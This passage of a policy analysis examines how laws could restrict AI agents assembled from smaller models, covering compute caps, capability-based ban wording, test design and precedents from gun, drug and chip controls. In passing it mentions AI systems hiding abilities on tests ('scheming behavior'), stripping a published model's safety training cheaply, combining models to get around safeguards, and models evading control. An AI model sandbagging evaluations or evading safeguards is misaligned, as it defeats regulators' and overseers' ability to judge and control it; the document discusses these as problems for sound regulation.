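The 15% line for fine-tuning was calculated from published data on how models improve with scale. In that calculation, 14.4% more training computation reduces a model's prediction error by about 2%, roughly the smallest change researchers can distinguish from chance. The line exempts the many small companies that adapt models for their own use, since fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% as much computation as the original training. However, Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a method that greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1% to 1% extra computation, which their rule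 would not cover.

The proposals mainly address the EU's AI Act and Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order that has since been rescinded. The American proposals therefore no longer have a federal rule to amend, though the European ones still have the AI Act.

Aguirre's accounting includes the computation used for fine-tuning, for training a teacher model and for producing each answer, so a developer cannot hide work by moving it from one stage to another. But the cap does not adjust for real gains in efficiency. If expanding an old model halves the computation needed, the counted total also halves, and developers can do more under the same cap.

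### How much capability assembly restores

The best measurements are of the simplest assembly, in which one model attempts the same task many times and a program or another model picks the best result. In a mathematics test that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, making ten times as many attempts helped as much as using five times as much training compute. In a coding test, using 1,000 times as much compute to run the model helped more than using 100 times as much to train it.

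By these estimates, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU threshold, could sometimes match one trained with 10^26. Only the developer of the larger model would have duties under the AI Act's presumption. The cost of each answer from the smaller model might rise a thousandfold, which rules this approach out for a cheap public chatbot but is less of an obstacle for someone with a few valuable tasks.

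The gains from extra computation per request also depend on the task. For most abilities, they level off once the extra computation has replaced about a 100-fold increase in training computation. In mathematics and coding, it can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase, but this takes 100,000 to a million times more computation per request. A likely reason for the difference is that a computer can often check a proof or test a program, and so find a correct answer among many attempts. Identifying the best of many business plans is harder.

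It is less clear what teams gain by dividing up a task, as in the financial analysis that Tomašev and colleagues imagined. Ansari writes in *Beyond Training* (2026) that a modest model can become a powerful agent once software gives it tools and a lasting memory, and that the capability lies "in the scaffolding as much as the model". This is plausible, but Ansari does not measure it.

A fair test would give a single model as much computation as the whole team, because otherwise the team might do better only by using more. The test should also separate jobs that split easily, such as reading a hundred reports, from jobs in which every step depends on the one before. In the second kind, each handover can lose information or pass on a mistake, so a team could do worse than one model.

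This distinction matters for anyone building an agent, but less for the existing laws, because a threshold based on training counts neither the gain from teamwork nor the gain from extra running time. Aguirre's caps would count the extra running time. His speed limit would therefore at least restrain a team's advantage if most of it came from additional computation, but not if most came from better organisation.

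Researchers have found that people can also sometimes combine models to get help that a single model's safeguards would block.

### A proof that safe parts can make an unsafe whole

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that regulators cannot, in general, avoid these questions by testing each model and allowing people to combine any that pass.

The proof treats an AI system as a set of capabilities, with rules under which some capabilities produce others. A rule may require several capabilities at once. In Spera's travel example, a system can book a flight only after it has compared prices and checked visa requirements. Starting with the system's initial capabilities, one applies every rule whose requirements are met, adds the resulting capabilities to the set, and repeats until nothing new appears. The system is safe if the final set contains nothing on a list of forbidden capabilities.

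The counterexample needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, and *f* is forbidden. One rule says that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together produce *f*. An agent with only *u*₁ can't use the rule, so it passes the test. An agent with only *u*₂ passes for the same reason, but together the two agents can reach *f*. This cannot happen if every rule needs just one capability, because one of the agents would reach *f* by itself and fail the test.

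Binary chemical weapons have the same structure. The mathematics is simple, and Spera acknowledges that logicians and security researchers have long known similar results. For AI law, the result means that certifying each model cannot guarantee the safety of everything people build from those models.

The theorem assumes that some capabilities work only in combination, that a system never loses a capability, and that there is a fixed list of what is forbidden. The basic version also assumes that its rules always work, but two real agents with the right skills may still fail. The theorem does not imply that most combinations are dangerous.

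Spera examined 900 records of AI agents using several software tools and found joint requirements in 42.6% of them. These were ordinary tasks, so the figure suggests that joint requirements are common but doesn't measure how often they lead to harm.

If officials knew all the rules, they could check a proposed team quickly by pooling its capabilities and working out what it could reach. They could also test whether a given set is a *minimal* dangerous combination, meaning one that becomes safe if any member is removed, by running the same check on the whole set and then again with each member left out. Spera claims that this test is computationally hard, which appears to be a mistake. Listing every dangerous combination could still take impossibly long, because there may be so many. The larger obstacle is that nobody has a complete set of such rules for real models.

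The theorem also doesn't support a cap on total computation in particular, because it concerns skills, not FLOP. Two small models with complementary skills might together be able to do something forbidden, even if they were trained with very little computation. Adding up their computation, as Aguirre would, makes large combinations illegal but doesn't identify which small ones are dangerous.

### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

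A more immediate problem for the proposed cap is Kaplan's disclosure in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

A cap of 10^27 FLOP is more than ten times the training compute of one such model, so ten entirely different models of this kind could contribute to a single answer and stay under it. The cap would therefore hardly restrict a team of near-frontier models, even though adding up the models' training compute was meant to stop people from assembling something stronger than the law allows.

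The disclosure does not cover every model. A reply to backslashN's post points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more computation, and *my picture of the present in ai* estimates about 10^27 FLOP for one of them, Mythos. If that estimate is right, the cap would come close to forbidding the largest models while still allowing very capable smaller ones.

Aguirre wrote that better algorithms might require a lower cap, or make computation largely irrelevant, and he proposed an international agency with the power to adjust the cap. He also conceded that a cap would probably not prevent dangerously disruptive AI unless it was "quite low". But an agency that reviewed the cap every two years would fall far behind, even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, a threefold saving in computation each year. At that rate, developers in December 2026 would need only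 about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP to match what took 10^27 when Aguirre published his plan. At the fastest rate, a sixtyfold saving each year, they would need less than 10^24.

Smaller models also weaken the speed limit, because more copies can run within it. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) collected test results for more than 5,000 openly available models. The model size needed to reach a given average score fell about tenfold in a year. Puri warns that developers may have tuned some models for these tests, so real abilities may have improved less. But if a model ten times smaller could do the same work, about ten times as many copies could run within 10^20 FLOP/s.

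Lowering the limits enough to prevent some harmful uses of small models would also disrupt a good deal of legitimate business and research. Puri finds that ordinary work, such as predicting protein structures or training recommendation engines, can need more computation than those uses. Aguirre's caps have a different target, and governments could cut them tenfold without affecting most such work. If governments kept cutting them every year, though, the caps would eventually restrict it.

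Anthropic has reached a similar conclusion about reporting thresholds. It called 10^26 FLOP a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. Anthropic therefore seems to be arguing against its short-term interest, which makes its warning more credible.

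OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested basing voluntary limits partly on *pretraining loss*, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Unlike a FLOP count, it reflects improvements in algorithms, so a more efficient developer would reach the limit sooner. But Kaplan notes that it doesn't reflect the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. It also measures one model at a time, so a thousand copies working together have the same loss as one.

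## Defining a banned AI agent by what it can do

Legislators usually care about what an AI system can do and how little supervision it needs. Training compute and pretraining loss are proxies for these features, while a *capability-based definition* uses the features themselves. Like other functional definitions, it can cover one large model or several small ones joined by software. Several bills and proposals contain such definitions, though few would ban anything on that basis alone.

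### Definitions in current law and proposals

Aguirre would sort AI systems into five risk tiers by their autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system has strong autonomy if it performs, or "can easily be made to perform", many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight. It has strong generality if it handles many tasks that nobody specifically trained it for and can learn new ones. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best.

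In Aguirre's plan, the duties grow with the number of strong properties a system has. Developers must register a system with two of these properties before training it, and have it independently audited before release. For a system with all three, they must get government approval of a safety plan before training, guarantee a limit on the risk of major harm, and include a kill switch that nobody can remove. The top tier, an outright ban, applies only to models that also exceed the compute caps.

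The phrase "easily be made" matters much for assembled agents but is hard to apply consistently. Aguirre lists GPT-4, a 2023 model from OpenAI, as a system without strong autonomy, although anyone could put it in a loop with tools. Early agents of that kind may have been too unreliable to count as strongly autonomous. Aguirre also concedes that it may be hard to build a very general and capable model that people cannot easily make autonomous. If so, almost every strong general model belongs in the strictest licensing tier, and the autonomy test adds little.

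The EU's AI Act defines models and systems separately. *Article 3*, the European Commission's online copy of the Act's definitions, describes an AI system as "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", so a little autonomy is enough. It defines "high-impact capabilities" for general-purpose models as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" models of that type. When a company builds a model into a product, the duties for the model still apply alongside those for the system, according to *AI Act Documents*. The duties for models do not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect anyone's rights.

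The Act also defines some terms by use. A system's "intended purpose" depends partly on the provider's instructions and advertising, so marketing can affect its legal status, as it can for unfinished gun frames. The definition of foreseeable misuse includes interaction with other AI systems, which gives officials some basis for considering how systems are combined, if the provider could have expected the combination.

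The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, defines artificial superintelligence by three characteristics that the AI "exhibits, or can easily be modified to exhibit": long autonomous operation in pursuit of broad objectives, performance that matches or exceeds humans in most domains or tasks, and a potential capacity to alter itself in ways that could escape human control. Each is defined by whether the AI "can enable a device or software" to behave that way. This wording could cover a model that does nothing by itself but supplies the reasoning for someone else's agent.

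However, the bill attaches no duties to this definition. Its duties fall on developers of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, who must join a federal testing programme or pay at least $1 million a day. The programme would merely study superintelligence and plan for it. The bill defines an AI system as a particular "model, program, or tool", so a court might have to decide whether to add up the operations used to train every model inside one program.

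A bill from Bernie Sanders, an independent senator, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, goes much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary of the bill, describes two kinds of system that nobody could develop or deploy. One matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or "can easily be modified" to do so. The other could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Anyone who violates the ban or tries to circumvent it could face up to 20 years in prison.

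Press reports of the bill's unveiling in September 2026 describe a narrower test. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, writes that the system must exceed human cognitive ability, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also uses "exceeds". The difference could decide whether the ban covers products already on sale. Aguirre wrote in March 2025 that general AI systems matched typical humans on a wide variety of tasks. If "human performance" means a typical person's performance, a test that includes "match" may cover an ordinary chatbot.

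Roll Call adds that the bill bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify their own functions. A poker program that bluffs arguably deceives humans, so the ban's scope depends heavily on how the bill defines the capacity to deceive.

The FRONTIER Act sorts developers by size, according to *Frontier Act Section by Section*, a July 2026 summary from Representative Lori Trahan's office. The top tier requires gross revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in specified spending. A small company that assembles an agent from other people's models would be outside that tier, however capable its agent. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading control, or committing acts such as cyberattacks and theft "without meaningful human oversight". The risk must involve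 at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in one incident.

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), outlines a regime based on an international agreement that MIRI researchers proposed in 2025. He calls a system "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm, can substantially help develop a system that does, or could be modified to do either. But the rule itself would prohibit training above a compute threshold. The capability-based definition is the reason for the threshold and the basis for deciding when governments should lower it.

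| Definition | Attaches to | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Aguirre: strong autonomy, generality and intelligence | System | Licence for training and deployment |
| EU: high-impact capabilities | Model | Duties for the model's provider |
| EU: intended purpose | Use of a system | Duties that depend on the use |
| U.S. Senate bill: superintelligence | Any AI, including one that enables other software | Study only |
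| Sanders and Casar: superintelligence | System | Ban on developing and deploying |
| FRONTIER Act: catastrophic risk | A model's contribution to harm | Duties for developers, graded by company size |
| Barnett: catastrophically dangerous | System, including what it could become | Reason for a ban on large training runs |

### Proving what a system can do

A prosecutor or licensing official would need evidence that a system had the forbidden abilities, such as a comparison with human experts. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science questions, human experts averaged 70%. By early 2025, according to Aguirre, three OpenAI models had scored 56% (GPT-4o), 78% (o1) and 88% (o3). A legal limit at the experts' average would have separated GPT-4o from the other two. That limit would be of little use now, because o3 was already close to the maximum and newer models are much stronger.

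Exam questions also reveal little about whether a system can work alone for a week. To measure this, evaluators time skilled people on a range of jobs, give the same jobs to the AI, and estimate the length of job at which it succeeds half the time. A statute that uses this measure has to specify the success rate. If doubling a job's length halves the odds of success, a system that succeeds half the time on 40-hour jobs will succeed 80% of the time on jobs of about 10 hours, and 90% of the time on jobs of about four and a half. A 20-hour limit would ban this system if the law used the 50% success rate, but allow it if the law used 80% or 90%.

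Autonomy needs a separate measure, because a system may be able to do a long job only if someone keeps correcting it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes five levels. At level 0 a system only answers prompts. At level 1 it uses tools with human confirmation, and at level 2 it carries out multi-step plans with human checkpoints. At level 3 it acts for extended periods with delegated authority, and at level 4 it can acquire resources, create further agents or modify its own deployment. Officials could establish much of this from a system's permissions and logs, which is easier than measuring intelligence.

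Chance also affects test results. If the legal threshold is completing half of 100 tasks, a system with a true success rate of 45% will reach it by luck about 18% of the time. With 400 tasks, this falls to about 2.5%. But if each task takes a skilled person 40 hours, timing one person on each of 400 tasks would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work. Officials would also have to replace tasks once the answers leaked into training data.

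A larger problem is that the result depends on the tester's choices, because a test of an agent measures the model together with its tools, instructions and budget. Aguirre estimates that o3 used between 10^21 and 10^22 FLOP on each question in ARC-AGI, a reasoning test whose questions take a competent person perhaps 10 to 100 seconds. A tester who allowed a thousandth of that computation might have concluded that the model was much weaker. A low score can therefore mean either that the system lacks an ability or that the tester did not try hard enough to find it.

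### The same weights on either side of the line

Suppose a ban applies to any system that completes at least half of an official set of tasks. In March, officials give a model basic tools and one attempt at each task, and it completes 20%. In June, a programmer publishes free software that runs the model five times on each task and picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. If each attempt at any task independently has a 20% chance of success, the model's score rises to 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%, with no change to its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

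The size of the jump depends on why the first score was low. Suppose instead that the model has a 40% chance on half the tasks and no chance on the rest. It again scores 20% with one attempt, but five attempts raise its score only to about 46%, just under the line. Officials who know only the March score cannot tell which model they have, so they would have to test with several scaffolds and budgets.

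The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model can stop meeting the definition even though it can do everything it did before. A model that matches the most advanced ones in January may be well behind by December. This suits a law that directs extra oversight to the leading models, but it would make a strange ban, since a forbidden model could become lawful once someone built a stronger one.

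### A draft ban and four cases

No wording can be judged without cases. The following ban is an invented example, with one sentence of prohibition:

> No one may make, supply or run an AI system that can complete at least half of the official test tasks without human direction.

The test has 400 tasks from 20 occupations, and each task takes a skilled person about 40 hours. "AI system" includes any models and software that work together, whoever made them. "Able" refers to what the system can do in its present form on a fixed budget. "Human direction" means that a person understands and decides the significant steps.

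**A coding assistant in a loop.** A coding assistant answers one request at a time and does not meet the test for a banned agent. A user writes a short script that feeds the assistant's output back to it until a job is finished. Because the model is general, the looped version can complete 55% of the test's tasks, including those in law and accounting, though the user only writes programs with it. The user has broken the law by making and running the looped version, probably without knowing it, but the company that sells the assistant has not.

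A retailer uses a scheduler to connect 12 narrow tools that forecast sales, read invoices and order stock. They run for months without supervision, but together they complete only 5% of the tasks, so the ban does not apply. If the retailer keeps adding tools for other jobs, one of them will eventually bring the system under the ban, and the retailer may not notice which.

Suppose a consultancy uses a thousand agents for clients' legal, accounting and marketing work. Every hour, the agents stop until a manager approves their next steps. Even if she spends the whole hour reading, she has only 3.6 seconds for each agent. That is too little time to understand or decide the significant steps, so the ban applies if the agents pass the test. The hourly checkpoint puts the system at level 2 on Toh and Jain's scale, but in practice it works more like level 3. With ten agents, the manager would have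 six minutes for each, and it would be much harder to decide whether the ban applies.

Suppose one person publishes a model's weights and a stranger publishes a scaffold that works with many models. A third person combines the two in ten minutes and uses the result to run a small business. Neither part alone meets the definition of a banned agent, so only the third person has broken the law. Ansari treats developers, deployers, users, and people who fine-tune models or build scaffolds as separate roles because each can defeat controls aimed at the others.

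### How four phrases move the cases

Replacing "is able to" with "is designed to", "can readily be made to" or "is operated so as to" changes several of these results.

| Item | Able to | Designed to | Readily made to | Operated so as to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant as sold | Allowed | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
| The same assistant in the user's loop | Banned | Allowed | Banned | Allowed |
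| Retailer's 12 tools and scheduler | Allowed | Allowed | Uncertain | Allowed |
| Thousand agents with hourly approval | Banned | Disputed | Banned | Banned |
| Published model alone | Allowed | Allowed | Banned once a suitable scaffold exists | Allowed |
| Published scaffold alone | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Model and scaffold joined | Banned | Banned | Banned | Banned while it runs |

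A ban on agents "designed to" do something would not cover the user with the loop, who built it for programming. The consultancy could also argue that its system is exempt, because the maker included an approval step and can say it intended the work to be supervised. This wording is fairest to people who create a capable system by accident, but it rewards makers who describe powerful products modestly.

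"Readily made to" covers the coding assistant and the published model, because someone could turn either into an agent in minutes. It would cover the thousand agents even if the approvals were thorough, provided an operator could switch the approvals off. Whether it covers the retailer depends on how easily the retailer's scheduler accepts new tools. The test may also be unfair to the published model's developer, because a release that was lawful in March could become unlawful in June when a stranger publishes a scaffold. As Toh and Jain point out, a developer cannot monitor or withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. Lawmakers could judge a model by the scaffolds available on its release date, but then people could use later scaffolds to build agents from parts that stay lawful.

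A ban worded "operated so as to" would not cover the user with the loop, because he only writes programs with it. It would cover the consultancy's and the small business owner's systems while they do broad unsupervised work. This wording interferes least with research and ordinary products, but officials would need to know how people use their systems. Ansari notes that monitoring individual queries affects users' privacy much more directly than monitoring training runs, and a company that hosts models cannot see what someone runs on a home computer.

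The scaffold alone is lawful in every column because it contains no model, so it is not an AI system. Banning it would probably require a rule on software that controls models, which would cover a lot of ordinary code.

### Whether such a ban could work

The argument for a capability-based ban on agents has five premises:

1. An agent's danger depends mainly on what it can do without supervision.
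2. A statute can describe that ability clearly enough for people to know when they are breaking the law.
3. The description can leave most useful AI alone.
4. Officials can establish what a system can do before it causes serious harm.
5. Developers cannot cheaply hide a system's abilities or stay just below the line.

If all five are true, the ban would work even for agents assembled from small models.

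An AI system's ability to work unsupervised is a plausible but incomplete measure of its danger. A system with expert knowledge of viruses could be dangerous even if it only answered questions. Aguirre would place such a system in a higher tier than its low autonomy suggests, but the draft ban wouldn't cover it. This gap is a reason to add a second rule for dangerous subjects, much as Toh and Jain rate a system's field of use separately, but it doesn't show that broad autonomous agents are safe.

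Vagueness is a more serious objection to the wording in the American bills. People differ enormously in their ability at any kind of work, as Aguirre stresses, so there is no single human level to match. A system that beat human experts in seven fields out of ten would exceed human performance in "most" fields, as the U.S. Senate bill requires, but whether seven is a "broad range" is unclear. Defendants facing 20 years in prison would surely cite the ruling that ATF's open list of factors for gun kits was too vague.

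A fixed test answers much of this objection, because half of 400 tasks is a precise threshold. But the law would still be hard to apply. The user with the looped assistant could read the statute and not know that the loop would score 55%, since an individual cannot afford to run the test. Lawmakers could limit punishment to people who know that their system exceeds the threshold, and publish the results for common combinations of models and scaffolds. A stricter duty on suppliers would be fair, because a large company can run the test itself.

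Whether the ban is too broad depends on which properties a system must combine. Under Aguirre's tiers, a self-driving delivery van that drives as well as an expert has autonomy and intelligence but little generality, so it stays out of the strictest licensing tier. Toh and Jain assign a system to the highest tier that any one measure indicates, so high autonomy alone moves it towards the top. Their scheme restricts access instead of banning systems, so this rule does less harm than it would in a criminal law. The 20 occupations in the draft ban keep the van and the retailer's tools from being banned.

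That protection will weaken for general software. If office programs become routinely able to work unsupervised for a week, a fixed threshold will ban products that millions of people use. Britain's ban on psychoactive substances spared familiar products by listing exemptions, but a list of exempt AI products would give their makers an advantage over new competitors. Raising the threshold would keep widely used products legal, but it would also allow the abilities that the ban was meant to prevent. Lawmakers would have to decide whether they object to those abilities themselves or only to their arriving too quickly.

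The main weakness of "able to" is that capability must be proved before harm occurs, but nobody can test an assembled agent until someone assembles it, and by then the model exists. Barnett argues that governments should stop dangerous models before training, because it is almost impossible to verify that a model has been deleted afterwards. The weights of the leading openly available models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A copy can also run on a tiny fraction of the chips needed to train the model.

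Testing a model with the best available scaffolds before its release would help. The U.S. Senate bill would let the government demand a model's weights and code, and calls for tests at least as thorough as the attacks experts expect in the real world. Aguirre would hold developers strictly liable unless they show that their system is safe, limited or "passive". A system counts as passive only if it has very little ability to act alone "even under modest modification". Officials could also leave a margin by refusing release to any model that completes at least 15% of the tasks with current scaffolds. In the March example, that rule would have stopped both the model that later reached 67% and the one that never passed 50%.

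No margin is certain to be large enough, because testers cannot try scaffolds that nobody has invented. Safeguards on a published model are also cheap to remove. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat for under $200. They conclude that tests of a published model are a poor guide to the versions other people make from it. The premise therefore holds fairly well for agents that a company hosts, since officials can retest them and order changes, but it is weak for published models that strangers can modify and combine.

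Finally, a developer could game the test by training a model to do badly on tasks that look official, or by tuning a product to complete only 49% of them. An AI system might also hide its abilities on its own, which the U.S. Senate bill includes under "scheming behavior". Keeping the test tasks secret would make gaming harder, but a company cannot check its own product against a secret test. Officials could publish the test's scope and past tasks but keep the next tasks secret, as universities do with exams. They could also let developers submit systems for a ruling before release.

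Testers can also look for hidden ability by briefly training a copy of the model on sample tasks. If its score jumps after this brief training, the model probably had most of the ability already. A product tuned to score 49% is harder to deal with because its ability really is below the threshold. Gun companies that sold almost-finished frames also stayed just short of the legal definition, but regulators have an advantage with AI. An AI company usually has to keep improving its product to keep customers, and each new version can trigger another test, whereas an unfinished frame doesn't change until the buyer works on it.

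## Which legal techniques carry over to AI

Combining a published model with a published scaffold is like pairing a nearly finished gun frame with the tools to complete it. The table compares how earlier laws dealt with such parts.

| Technique | Where used | What it stopped | Next way round it | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a key part | Gun frames, US, from 1968 | Lawful sale of unmarked frames by gun makers | Nearly finished frames in kits | A part that every gun needs |
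| Readily-convertible test | Gun kits, US, from 2022 | Lawful sale of complete kits without a licence | Home printing and milling | Businesses to license |
| Ban on a conversion part | Auto sears and, later, pistol "switches", US, from 1986 | Lawful private purchase of new devices | Smuggling and 3D printing | Few makers, which it never had |
| Definition by mechanism | Machine guns, US | Private purchase of new machine guns | Bump stocks, forced reset triggers | No other mechanism with the same effect |
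| Combination-of-parts clause | Machine-gun parts, US | One person lawfully keeping a full set | Possibly, sharing the parts among several people | Proof of who controls the parts |
| Listing by name | Drug precursors, EU and UN | Most trade in the first BMK substitute | New designer precursors | Listing faster than chemists switch |
| Closing suppliers | Methamphetamine precursors, US, 1995 | Over half the supply, for some months | New suppliers | Two companies with most of the market |
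| Class-wide control | Finished fentanyl drugs, China, 2019 | Nearly all direct shipments to the US | Precursor exports | A chemical structure that officials could describe |
| Ban by effect | Psychoactive substances, UK, 2016 | Most open sales in shops | Street dealing | Shops that sold openly |
| Ban by purpose | Chemical weapons, from 1997 | Lawful production of any agent as a weapon | Hidden stocks, and chlorine, in Syria | Inspections and records |
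| Catch-all clause | Unlisted exports, US and EU | Lawful sales to known weapons programmes | Distributors and third countries | Proof of what the exporter knew |
| Incorporation rule | Foreign goods made with American parts or tools | Lawful sale to some restricted buyers | Third countries; in time, perhaps, non-American tools | Tools that factories cannot easily replace |
| Performance limit | AI chips, US, from 2022 | Unlicensed sale of the fastest chips to China | Chips just under the limit, rental and smuggling | A few chip factories |

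Only the BMK, methamphetamine, fentanyl and British entries include a measured change in supply. The others list only what became illegal, and much of that activity may have continued.

### Conditions for success

The legal techniques worked best when the controlled part had no easy substitute, only a few companies supplied it, and copying it was slow or expensive. Officials also needed a measurable threshold or good evidence of purpose, and they had to update the rule faster than makers could adapt.

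AI chips meet the conditions on substitutes, suppliers and copying fairly well. Barnett notes that a handful of suppliers also dominate the high-bandwidth memory and the lithography machines that chip factories need. Models meet the conditions badly, because one general model can often replace another and copying a one-terabyte model over a gigabit connection takes a little over two hours. Training also leaves copies of a model on many chips and in saved checkpoints, so even an honest developer would struggle to prove that it had deleted them all.

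Computation is easy to measure. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies report each customer's total twice a year, using a simple formula:

Compute = peak speed × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

A customer who rents 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, and runs them at 40% utilisation for 30 days uses about 10^26 FLOP, which would stand out in any audit. But a thousand copies of a model running continuously as agents, each using 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, would use only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a month. An audit designed to find large training runs would miss them.

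Other proposals have the same gap. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) would make organisations declare "large-scale" use of computation, which it loosely defines as thousands of chips. The thousand agents would need about 200 chips at full speed, or 500 at 40% utilisation. A threshold low enough to cover them would also cover many ordinary businesses.

Evidence of purpose may be better for AI than for most goods. An agent needs instructions, usually in words, and the company that hosts its model receives them, whereas a steel tube carries no record of what its buyer wants to do with it. The company may not keep the instructions for long, though. By default OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, according to Ansari, and approved customers can have it keep none of their content. An agent whose model runs on its owner's machine leaves no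 record with any provider.

Updating the rules fast enough looks hardest. The US government took about 13 months to revise its first chip limits, and 37 months to go from requesting comments on remote access to regulating it. Even at the slowest rate of algorithmic progress that Barnett cites, the computation needed for a given ability falls about thirtyfold in 37 months. Barnett's answer is to slow AI developers as well, by restricting research that makes AI more capable in general or helps people train models across scattered computers. Barnett thinks that without some restriction of this kind, governments could not hold back AI progress for more than a few months. Restricting research would require governments to supervise researchers, which is a much heavier burden than licensing chips.

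### Chips, weights, hosted access and scaffolding

An AI law that controls a key part could control any of these four.

Chips are the closest match to the gun frame. Ansari reports that Belfield, who writes on AI governance, sees the American chip controls as the start of a non-proliferation regime and proposes a chip treaty modelled on the one for nuclear weapons. The comparison works well for training, which needs scarce equipment in large buildings, but less well for running a finished model, which can take only a few chips.

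Barnett would limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from large data centres, where officials can find the chips. New chips would also work only after verifying their location. Meters inside chips could count operations, but Ansari cites an estimate that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

Weights resemble a firearm's frame in one way, since no agent works without a model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The government never enforced that rule, and in November 2026 it removed the export classification for weights, according to Morrison Foerster. Such a control can help while a company keeps its weights secret, but it can no more control published weights than the ban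 on switches can control a printable design.

Hosted access is the most promising choice. The provider keeps the weights and answers requests, so it can identify customers, limit their use and cut them off. Ansari's *Beyond Training* rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting models in use, and finds that the technology behind fifteen is already in commercial use. These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgement, although a second rater agreed exactly on five of the seven that both assessed. But the paper finds the technology reliable only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has modest skills, and it rates none of the methods adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

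Scaffolding is the worst choice. A programmer can write a basic loop in an afternoon, and no small group of companies supplies it.

### Parts in different hands

A combination-of-parts clause for AI would treat a model, a scaffold and enough computing power as a banned agent before anyone put them together. If it applied to one person's possessions, it would cover almost any programmer with a downloaded model and a good computer. These parts are common, like the household goods that could make a crude bomb, so the clause would have to require evidence that the person meant to build an agent.

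The clause would also miss many real agents. A customer may write the scaffold, rent the model from one company and store the agent's memory with another, so nobody possesses all three parts. Constructive possession could help, because the customer has the power to start and direct them all. Each provider can switch off its own part but may not know that the others exist. The fairest rule would therefore hold the person who directs the combined system responsible, and a provider only if it knows what that person is doing.

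Export rules can also add up parts by limiting the total a buyer receives in a year. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* explains that the 2025 diffusion rule let a company in most countries receive chips with a total processing performance of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence. That is about 1,700 of Nvidia's H200s. A buyer could not evade the limit by placing many small orders, but ten separate buyers would each have had their own allowance. A similar limit on AI use would need an ownership test like the one in the suspended affiliates rule, and even that would not combine the use of strangers who cooperate without common ownership.

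The chemical weapons treaty addresses the problem of permitted parts by treating each part as a weapon if its holder intends it for that use. A similar rule for AI would let prosecutors charge someone who supplied only the model or only the scaffold, but they would have to prove what that person intended. Most people who publish models and scaffolds have no specific use in mind and only want others to find them useful.

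### What cloud and model providers would have to know

Several proposals would make cloud companies check their customers, as banks do to prevent money laundering. Egan and Heim made an early, detailed one, which Ansari summarises in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Their proposal would have a provider verify who owns and runs a customer's business and how the customer plans to use the computation. The provider would then count chip-hours and raise a warning at set fractions of a legal threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code.

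*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further by proposing that customers be required to document their AI projects and confirm that they follow safety rules, and that providers check customers' names against international watchlists. Customers who failed the checks could not rent computation above the threshold.

In January 2024, the US government proposed customer checks for cloud companies. The rule would have required these companies and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers and tell the government when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers*. The policy archive AGORA, in *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025.

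The chip rules have since added narrower duties. Under the January 2026 policy in the Federal Register (2026), a Chinese buyer of licensed chips must screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), a rule from November, requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those in online shops, so providers also need to know something about how customers use the chips.

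Congress has considered broader measures. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on 12 January 2026, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries (*US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026)). Voluntary reporting helps honest companies share what they know, but drug precursor controls suggest that reporting will be uneven and the least careful companies will not take part.

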